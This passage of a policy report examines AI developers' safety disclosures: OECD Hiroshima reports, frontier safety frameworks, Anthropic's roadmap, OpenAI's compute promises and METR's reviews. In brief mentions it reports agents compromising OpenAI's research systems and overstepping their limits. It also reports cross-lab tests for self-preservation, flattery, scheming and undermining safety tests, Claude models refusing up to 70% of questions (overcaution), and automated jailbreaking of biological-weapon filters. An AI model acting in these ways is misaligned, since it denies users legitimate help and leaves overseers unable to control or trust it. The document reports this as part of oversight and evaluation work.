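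A second version of the form followed in 2026, and by 30 November the OECD had published 35 reports that used it. Of the 25 earlier filers, 16 had reported again, including 14 of the first 19. That is a respectable rate, given that dropping out carries no penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among those that reported again.

The reports have not been annual, though. All 14 of those second reports came out more than 17 months after the first. The OECD was revising the questionnaire, which may explain the delay, but AI developers can release several models in that time.

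Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have never filed a Hiroshima report. Only six of the 12 companies that had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025 have ever filed one. The number of filers is growing mainly because other kinds of organisation are joining. Nineteen of the 2026 reports came from first-time filers, including the Paris transport operator RATP and the legal research company Jus Mundi. Cohere was the only first-time filer with a frontier safety framework.

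OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under the new version, but fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Mistral was on the list but had not filed. Amazon and SoftBank were also on the list and had not filed a second report. They may still do so, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anthropic filed without being on the list.

### What the OECD learned from the first reports

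The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analysed the 20 reports the OECD had at the time. Five more first-round reports, including Amazon's, came out after the analysis, although the OECD website now describes all 25 as part of it.

The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives ten findings. Larger technology companies tended to look at risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of testing for them. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that serve consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which the public does not see. Large companies were trying out watermarks and other ways to mark AI-generated content, but few organisations used them.

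The OECD also reported that investment in AI safety was growing. This may well be true, but the reports could show only that companies described more activity, because the questionnaire asks for no spending figures and there was no earlier round to compare with.

The evidence of benefits inside the organisations is more persuasive. Several participants told the OECD that preparing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and had got technical, legal and executive staff talking to one another. A company could gain these benefits even if nobody outside read its report. This evidence is self-reported, but the participants had little reason to invent it.

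The OECD accepted that readers could compare the reports only to a limited extent. Companies that train frontier models had answered the same questions as small firms that build on other companies' models. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also found that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had little structure. Participants asked for more structured answers, a shared glossary and separate questions for different kinds of organisation.

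They objected strongly to any ranking, however, arguing that it could penalise honesty. That concern is reasonable as long as nobody checks the answers. A developer that admits it has not finished securing its data centres would rank below one that has the same problem but doesn't disclose it. If a reviewer could find the problem at both companies, the honest one would have much less to lose by admitting it. A scheme therefore probably has to verify companies' answers before ranking them.

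### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched the second version in Paris on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it at its Ministerial Council Meeting on 2 June. It kept the seven sections but changed some of the questions. Organisations now choose from set answers and add an explanation, instead of writing mostly free text. Model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI each get questions suited to their role. The OECD also added material on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

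The main purpose was to attract small and medium-sized companies. When it announced the launch, the OECD also said that participants would provide "comparable information". Separate questions for model developers should help, because readers can now compare OpenAI's answers with Google's without reading through responses to questions meant for a transport operator.

Set answers make it easy to count how many companies do something but can hide how well they do it. Suppose two developers both tick a box for external testing, but one gave outsiders two days with a finished model and the other gave them three months with several early versions. The two would look identical unless their written explanations showed the difference. The one yes-or-no question in the first version had this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered yes, so a reader could learn almost nothing by comparing their answers.

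Official help with the form may also make the explanations more alike. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, draws on earlier filers' answers to explain each question's purpose and the elements of an answer. A small company will find this useful, but it could also follow the guide to write a convincing answer regardless of what its engineers do.

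The OECD's next analysis was to draw on reports filed by 1 September 2026. At the end of November, the OECD's page of reports did not mention a new analysis. The first analysis came about five months after the first reports, so a similar pace would put the next in early 2027. It will be the first chance to compare the same organisations over time, although the changes to the questions will make this harder.

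### Two answers to the same question

The first version asked each organisation to describe how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development. It gave the example of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic published answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI answered at length in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It wrote that it had worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers before launching GPT-4o. They spoke 45 languages between them, represented 29 countries and had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also wrote that METR and Apollo Research had tested another model, o1, and that the company had reported their findings.

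In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic replies with a single sentence that refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It answers most of the other questions the same way.

A reader could not fairly rank the two companies on these answers. OpenAI's is more informative because the company wrote more on the form, which is little evidence that it tests more thoroughly. OpenAI still does not say what result would have delayed the launch or whether its next model would be tested the same way, the two things a reviewer would most want to know. Using testers from 29 countries suggests effort, but they could have missed the model's most dangerous abilities.

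The answers are also hard to check a year later. OpenAI's figures describe a launch that had already happened, so they remain true whatever the company does next. If it used ten outside testers for a later model, it would not break any commitment in this answer.

Anthropic's answer refers to a page that has since changed. By July 2026 the *Voluntary Commitments* page described a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that Anthropic first published in December 2025, so anyone following the April 2025 reference would be reading later text. A PDF of what seems to be an earlier version of Anthropic's hub still exists, and a determined reader could compare the two, but the answer gives no date or version number. Keeping a single page up to date is sensible for a company, but an annual review needs a fixed copy.

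OpenAI also cross-referenced its answers. When asked in the second section how it deals with risks across a system's life, it began by saying it had partly covered this in the first and second sections.

Some answers are much easier to check than others. Anthropic wrote that when it releases a new model, it publishes a report on it or an addendum to an earlier report. Anyone can check this on release day by looking for the document. The company also wrote that all its staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards. That claim is just as definite, but checking it would require a reviewer with access to the company's training records.

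### Frontier safety frameworks

Meta and xAI have never filled in the OECD's form, but both have published frontier safety frameworks. A framework suits a developer that wants to explain its approach in its own terms. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted how many of 12 companies' frameworks contained each of nine elements.

All 12 companies described safeguards on deployment, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the framework. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and nine gave conditions for halting deployment, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI, for example, gave conditions for halting deployment but not development. Seven companies intended to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. This matters because a model can look harmless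 if testers do not give it the tools or instructions that a determined user would.

The companies did not cover the same risks. OpenAI's framework dealt with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Meta's covered weapons and cyberattacks but did not list self-improvement. Cohere concentrated on more familiar harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination. Readers therefore could not compare how the three companies would handle the automation of AI research, because only OpenAI had a policy on it.

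Even when companies covered the same risk, they set different thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for weapons was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them. OpenAI's was a model that gave such people "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" is defined by a number, so two careful teams could test the same model against these definitions and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

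Companies normally revise their frameworks when they choose, although SB 53 now requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year. The law and the EU's code of practice also specify topics that a framework should address, but each company still sets its own thresholds. By July 2026, as legal deadlines approached, five leading developers had published fuller versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

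### Reports on models

Developers also publish reports on individual models, often called system cards or model cards. These usually describe what the model can do, where it fails, how the company tested it and which safeguards it added. They contain the most concrete evidence of the three formats because they give results for a particular system.

Companies publish model reports when they release the model, which is late for anyone who wants them to change their plans. They also choose most of the tests themselves. One developer may report an experiment on whether its model helps novices with biology, while another reports a multiple-choice exam on the same subject. The depth of the reports can vary widely even between two models from the same company.

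Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule rather than only at model launches. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company issues one every three to six months, and that the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages. In that edition, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A report tied to a release would not have covered that model. No other company has to follow Anthropic's format, so readers have no equivalent report to compare it with.

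### How 12 frameworks scored

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, has made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks.

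The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly do better. Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others checked them for consistency across companies. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

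| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
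| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. For example, the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, though appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough. Analysing risk is harder, and even the imaginary company would score only 39% on it.

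The researchers criticised discretionary phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". These appear where a company would have to do something expensive, such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot easily tell afterwards whether it kept its commitment. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If one lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still comply with their own frameworks.

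SaferAI deliberately gave discretionary language lower marks, so the low scores partly reflect its view of what a framework is for. A company might reasonably reply that it cannot specify safeguards for abilities that no model has yet. The researchers accept that some discretion may be practical and describe their criteria as an aspiration, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it does a third of what is necessary for safety.

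The scores in the table have other limitations. The researchers scored what companies had written and could not see what the companies did. They also gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study used the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and other developers have since revised theirs.

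The ranking also depends on the choice of evidence. Meta came out one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, partly because its framework describes specific ways an attack might unfold, while DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Another project, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of safety work and gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can write a better policy than its rival and still do less safety work, so peer reviewers would have to decide which of these they are judging before comparing companies.

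### What makes a promise checkable

A promise is much easier to check if the company sets a date and a measure, names who is responsible, and defines failure in advance. The existing formats contain promises with some of these features, but seldom all four.

If a commitment has no date, a company that has done nothing can always answer "not yet". A

public event can serve in place of a calendar date. Anthropic, for example, publishes a report with each new model, and everyone can see when a model is released. Events that only the company can see are less useful. Amazon's framework states that once a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", but an outsider may never learn that the model has crossed it.

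Amazon's sentence does name an owner, the development team, but "appropriate" gives no measure. A reviewer needs something specific to check, such as the share of staff with access to the weights, the number of days evaluators have with a model, or whether a document exists. The measure also has to be close to what people care about, because a developer could meet a target of 100 outside testers by hiring 100 people who know nothing about biology.

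Research results are harder to promise in this way, because a developer can't know in advance whether a new method for detecting deception will work. But it can promise to run a particular experiment by a set date, with a stated amount of computing power, and to publish the result even if it is unflattering. It would then break its promise only if it didn't do the work or didn't report it.

The owner of a promise should be a person or post with enough authority to get the work done. If the owner is just the company, the security team may think the research team is handling it, and a reviewer who finds a problem will not know whom to ask. Naming an owner also helps settle who can decide that a deadline no longer applies. Many frameworks don't make clear who has the final say.

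Companies are most likely to leave out the statement of failure, because it removes their room to argue later. If a company reached the 30 June goal for model weights only in August, its press office could call the result substantial progress. The reviewer would have little to interpret if the company had written in January that any unprotected copy on 1 July would count as a failure.

A company should be able to drop a goal that has become pointless or even dangerous. SaferAI found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of the changes. A company could address this with little effort by keeping every dated version online and adding a line to explain each change. The reviewer could then judge the company against the January wording and decide whether it had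 a good reason for the change.

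## Disclosing plans for safety spending and for new capabilities

A company reveals less by describing its current practices than by describing its plans. Suppose a developer writes that two employees must approve any copying of its largest model's weights. A thief who reads this learns that the weights will be difficult to steal. If the developer instead writes that it will introduce this rule in June, the thief learns that the weights will be easier to steal before then.

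Competitors can also use disclosed plans. If they know the size and start date of a training run, they can estimate roughly when to expect a stronger model. Even a safety plan can help them, since a company that moves 40 engineers to security for the spring will probably be slower to release something else.

Plans also change, often for good reasons. A research team may find in March that the method it meant to spend the year on doesn't work. If readers treat every change as a broken promise, the company will write a vaguer plan next year.

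### Anthropic's published safety plan

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest to a published safety plan. The company's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has required it to keep such a roadmap since February 2026. The policy describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, "not hard commitments", on which the company will openly grade its progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

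Anthropic publishes the goals partly to put pressure on itself. Much of the work requires several departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities, so a public deadline gives managers a reason to put the work first. The company also hopes other developers will publish their own goals.

In the version of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed five goals:

- 15 December 2026: publish a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.
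- 1 January 2027: build a system that investigates misuse of its models, starting with possible cyberattacks, with little or no human involvement.
- 1 January 2027: keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.
- 15 January 2027: publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.
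- 1 July 2027: achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

The July goal shows why security plans are hard to disclose. A reviewer needs the list of planned improvements to grade the goal, but that list also reveals the company's weaknesses.

Anthropic redacts the public version to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. It gives the full text to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. An employee who saw the company misreport a goal could object, but outsiders can't tell whether a redacted passage contains a goal that the company missed.

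A log on the same page records each change. Anthropic keeps the old wording, target dates and outcomes in a separate archive, *Previous goals* (2026). For some goals, it also recorded how confident it had been of success, so readers can check over time whether it tends to promise too much.

### How three of the goals turned out

In February, Anthropic set a goal of outperforming the hundreds of outsiders who compete for its bounties at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence". In October it reported that it had finished early. It had built an automated system and tested it on eight questions, each against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while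 the human contests had taken weeks to months.

This record is useful because Anthropic stated the test in February and gave figures in October. But Anthropic judged the result itself and had not yet published the fuller account it planned. The February goal also mentioned chemical weapons, while the reported comparison covered only the filters for biological weapons.

Another of Anthropic's goals was to explore how it would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls. By 15 May, it was to finish an inventory of the parts it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September, saying it wanted to use the same resources for the broader list of security improvements. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal and had built a prototype, but had not focused on the physical controls.

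A reviewer might reasonably accept both the delay and the grade, because Anthropic announced the delay before the deadline and a prototype is more than an inventory. But the archive lists the goal as completed, so someone who read only that line would not learn about the physical controls.

Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal, which was to check systematically by 1 October 2026 that its training followed Claude's Constitution, its public document on how its models should behave. It kept the document up to date and reported alignment tests for every model it assessed, but it tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed.

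The May version of the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) listed this goal among seven. On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired it to consider which goals would work better for alignment. Anthropic was candid about the shortfall, but the roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, only a continuing promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

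Anthropic writes the goals, grades them and decides when to drop them. None of the archived goals includes the name of the person responsible, and some are almost impossible to fail. For example, the January 2027 goal on the pace of development will count as met if Anthropic explains why it has no proposal. An outside reviewer could be most useful in grading the goals that Anthropic has changed or retired, since the company has the most reason to judge those generously.

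### Published goals for capabilities

OpenAI has been more specific about the abilities it wants to build. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported the same dates from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and described them as a prediction. OpenAI would not break a promise if a prediction proved wrong, but it now describes the dates as goals.

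In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI declared the intern goal met "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled person a few days. Its evidence came from its own records. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

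Knowing how often the agents succeed would be more useful. OpenAI used an AI system to judge this and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI did not state a minimum success rate for meeting the goal, so an outsider can't tell how narrowly it succeeded. The same problem will arise in March 2028 unless the company chooses a test beforehand.

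Anthropic has published an index of how far it has automated its research, but no target. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explained that the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It rated the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading the work meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

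Outsiders depend on the companies for such figures because, as Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. But each company measured its own progress, and nobody can compare a share of tasks with a ratio of working days. Asking staff how much faster they work may not help much either, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, which would be a better check.

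OpenAI's September post gave no dated safeguards for its 2028 goal, although OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but its main security improvements are not due until July 2027. A reviewer with both dates could ask whether Anthropic would hold back such a system or speed up the security work.

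### The promise of 20%

Promises about resources can be even harder to check. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort. The following May, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that amount.

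Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had said publicly that it sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned and about 25 members were left. The New Yorker later investigated Altman's record (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). According to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, the magazine found that the team had received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power.

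One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year for four years, or 5% a year, which would have given the team a quarter as much. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On that last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could have said that OpenAI had broken its promise until 2027, long after it disbanded the team.

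The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company acquired more chips, that amount would have become a smaller share of its total, so "20% for safety" makes the promise sound more generous than it was. A quarterly minimum would have been much clearer. OpenAI already reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and the team would have known within three months whether the company was keeping the promise.

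### What developers disclose now

Anthropic released figures on its computing power for safety work in September 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. The share was about 12% for research and development driven by AI itself. Anthropic warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research takes a lot of people's time but few chips.

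Journalists disagreed about what the figures covered. Raj and Mint both wrote that they were for safety work, but Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they were for "safety monitoring". Monitoring usually means watching what models do, which is only part of safety work. A reader of Ghaffary's article might therefore assume that the 6% to 12% excluded Anthropic's alignment research.

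The news reports give no figures from Anthropic for safety staff or spending. OpenAI's September post doesn't include these figures either, or the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety. Other developers may have published such figures, but Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reported that Anthropic urged its rivals to release measurements like its own, which suggests that such disclosure is uncommon.

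### How one budget can produce different figures

Suppose a developer uses 5 of its 100 units of computing power for alignment research, 15 for safety training and release tests, and 80 for everything else. Its safety share is 5% if it counts only the research and 20% if it also counts the training and tests. Either figure is defensible. Safety training reduces harm by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the developer would need to do much of it anyway to make a product customers could use.

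The next year the developer has 300 units and uses 9 of them for alignment research. Suppose safety training and release tests grow to 51 units because the new models are larger.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 100 | 300 |
| Alignment research | 5 | 9 |
| Safety training and release tests | 15 | 51 |
| Everything else | 80 | 240 |
| Share for alignment research alone | 5% | 3% |
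| Share for all safety work | 20% | 20% |

The company could truthfully announce that it had increased its alignment research by 80%, or that its safety share had stayed at 20%. A critic could also truthfully reply that the share for alignment research had fallen from 5% to 3%.

Readers need both the amount and the share, because either can matter more. If an important experiment needs 8 units, the researchers can now run it for the first time, whatever the company's total. But if the extra computing power produces models that can fail in many new ways, the researchers may fall behind even though they have nearly twice as much computing power as before.

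Real budgets include spending that is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down part of those systems. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips it used for reinforcement learning experiments with its most advanced models, the Astra class, went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI could count those runs as safety investment or as part of restarting its ordinary research. If it had used a week from that period as its sample, it might also have overstated how much it usually spends on safety.

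### A minimum disclosure

A developer could avoid most of these problems with a short annual statement, which an outside reviewer would check against its internal records. The statement would need to contain:

- The staff, money and computing power that went to safety over the whole year, alongside the company's totals.
- Separate figures for safety research, safety training and release tests, security, and monitoring, with a note of any work that also improves the product.
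- The definitions behind the figures. If the company changes one, it should recalculate the previous year's figures as well.
- A minimum amount for safety research in each quarter of the coming year and, a year later, the amount that the researchers actually received.
- The capabilities the company expects to reach, with a range of dates, and the safeguards it will finish before each one.

The capability plan should cover all of a company's models, because figures for only some of them can make a slowdown look much larger than it is. On 7 August, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on work with Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but those for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

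Competitors could learn something valuable even from this statement. In the invented example, a rival that knew alignment research had grown by 80% while its share fell from 5% to 3% could work out that the total had tripled, because 1.8 × 5 ÷ 3 = 3. The company therefore can't hide its growth by publishing only percentages. It could delay the figures until they were less useful to rivals, or publish only an auditor's confirmation that it had met its minimum.

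### Public and confidential filing

A developer could also give its plans to a government in confidence. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone) suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would report on their most powerful models before and during training, and again before and after release. Ideally, they would report at least a month before training began and a month before release. The reports would cover test results, the amount of computing power, and the number, type and location of the chips.

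Companies already have to work out their computing needs in advance, so this would require little new planning. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that a policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot. Their proposal did not include safety spending, but the same office could receive those figures too.

They identified two main risks. The reports might leak to competitors or attackers, so only a few trusted officials should see the full versions. Companies might also avoid running a test if they would have to report a bad result. To prevent this, the government could promise to limit how it used the information, and perhaps protect companies from liability. However, liability protection might weaken the negligence claims that Wildeford hoped would help enforce voluntary practices.

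Confidential filing would let officials see exact figures that no company would publish. If OpenAI had filed its 20% promise along with its quarterly budgets, an official could have noticed the shortfall within months. But if it had made the promise only in confidence, journalists would not have known to investigate. Officials might also have kept quiet, especially if their government wanted the company to move quickly.

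Public filing reassures rivals more than confidential filing does, and it lets employees compare what the company has announced with what they see at work. It suits safety goals, past spending and grades for earlier goals, because a company can publish most of this information without helping a thief. Details of unfinished security work and exact dates for training runs are better filed confidentially, and competition law may limit how much of this rivals can share directly.

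Anthropic already produces a full and a redacted version of its roadmap, so it could combine the two approaches fairly easily. It could give the full version to a government office or an outside reviewer, who would state publicly whether the redactions hid any goal the company had missed, weakened or dropped.

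## Reviews of AI developers' safety reports tried so far

Anthropic has let outsiders read unredacted versions of its risk assessments several times since 2025. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done most of these reviews and has found mistakes that nobody could have spotted from the public text. Developers have reviewed one another much less often. In the one clear case, two companies examined each other's models but not each other's plans.

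### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to see whether they would put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, resist jailbreaks, invent facts or scheme.

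Each company accessed the other's models through an API, the connection that paying software developers use. Each also relaxed some of its outer safeguards so they would not block the other's tests.

Anthropic judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions over the user's, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

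Encouragingly, the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI published criticisms of each other's models, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's models did as well as its own. But each company used tests it had built itself and knew its own models far better than the other's, so both warned against treating the results as a ranking. API access also didn't let either company see how the other secured its weights or what it would train next. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so by publication it was already replacing the models Anthropic had tested.

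The exercise does not seem to have become a regular event. Neither company appears to have published a second round by early December 2026.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can each decide that the omissions are that serious.

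Few models would meet Anthropic's definition of "highly capable." In February, the company reserved the term for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July, it specified that a model would not qualify while overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, but the new wording could also delay the first compulsory review. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

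Anthropic's reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they need reasons to be candid. Their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same applies to the people who do the review and their superiors, who also must not live with, or have family or romantic ties to, anyone at the company.

The reviewers receive the report with only the cuts that Anthropic needs to make for legal reasons. They assess whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds up and whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's conduct but can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or architecture. Since a Risk Report must also discuss missed goals from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a review of the whole report would cover part of the company's safety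 plan.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before the reviewers start. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

In an update of 29 April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust more control over reviews. The July version made further changes.

| Subject | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
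|---|---|---|
| Choice of reviewers | Anthropic consults the Trust | The Trust must approve them |
| Reviews at the Trust's request | No provision | Public or private |
| Employees who receive the full report | All with regular clearance | At least 200 |
| Dividing the report among reviewers | No provision | Allowed, if at least one of them reviews each part |

The Trust can therefore order a review that the policy would not otherwise require, which is useful when the company has judged its own model to be below the threshold. The last change makes it easier to find suitable experts, but a reviewer who reads only the biology section may miss a weakness that also affects the security section.

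The policy also calls for Anthropic to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures. The check does not cover whether following them improved safety.

### METR's first two reviews

METR began before any of these rules existed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting against people's intentions in ways that led to a catastrophe. It described the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later have.

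METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic (2025) asked METR and an internal team to comment on the redactions, and edited the report in response to their reviews. METR acknowledged that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and wrote that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

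METR then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly but could have added some analysis. METR published two versions of the review, one covering the report dated 11 February and the other covering a revised text that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised text.

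### A survey of 16 employees

METR's third review of Anthropic was much more critical. It covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, on whether AI could automate research and development and so speed up a dangerous technology. The report rated this risk "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as far from able to fully automate the work.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and therefore could not automate AI research. It also argued that AI research served as an early warning for other fields, because it was the field the company understood best. Opus 4.6 had already done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they could no longer settle whether it could easily do the entry-level job, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

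METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the non-public material its evaluators used. Anthropic gave them the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. They also used material from the earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public sabotage report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

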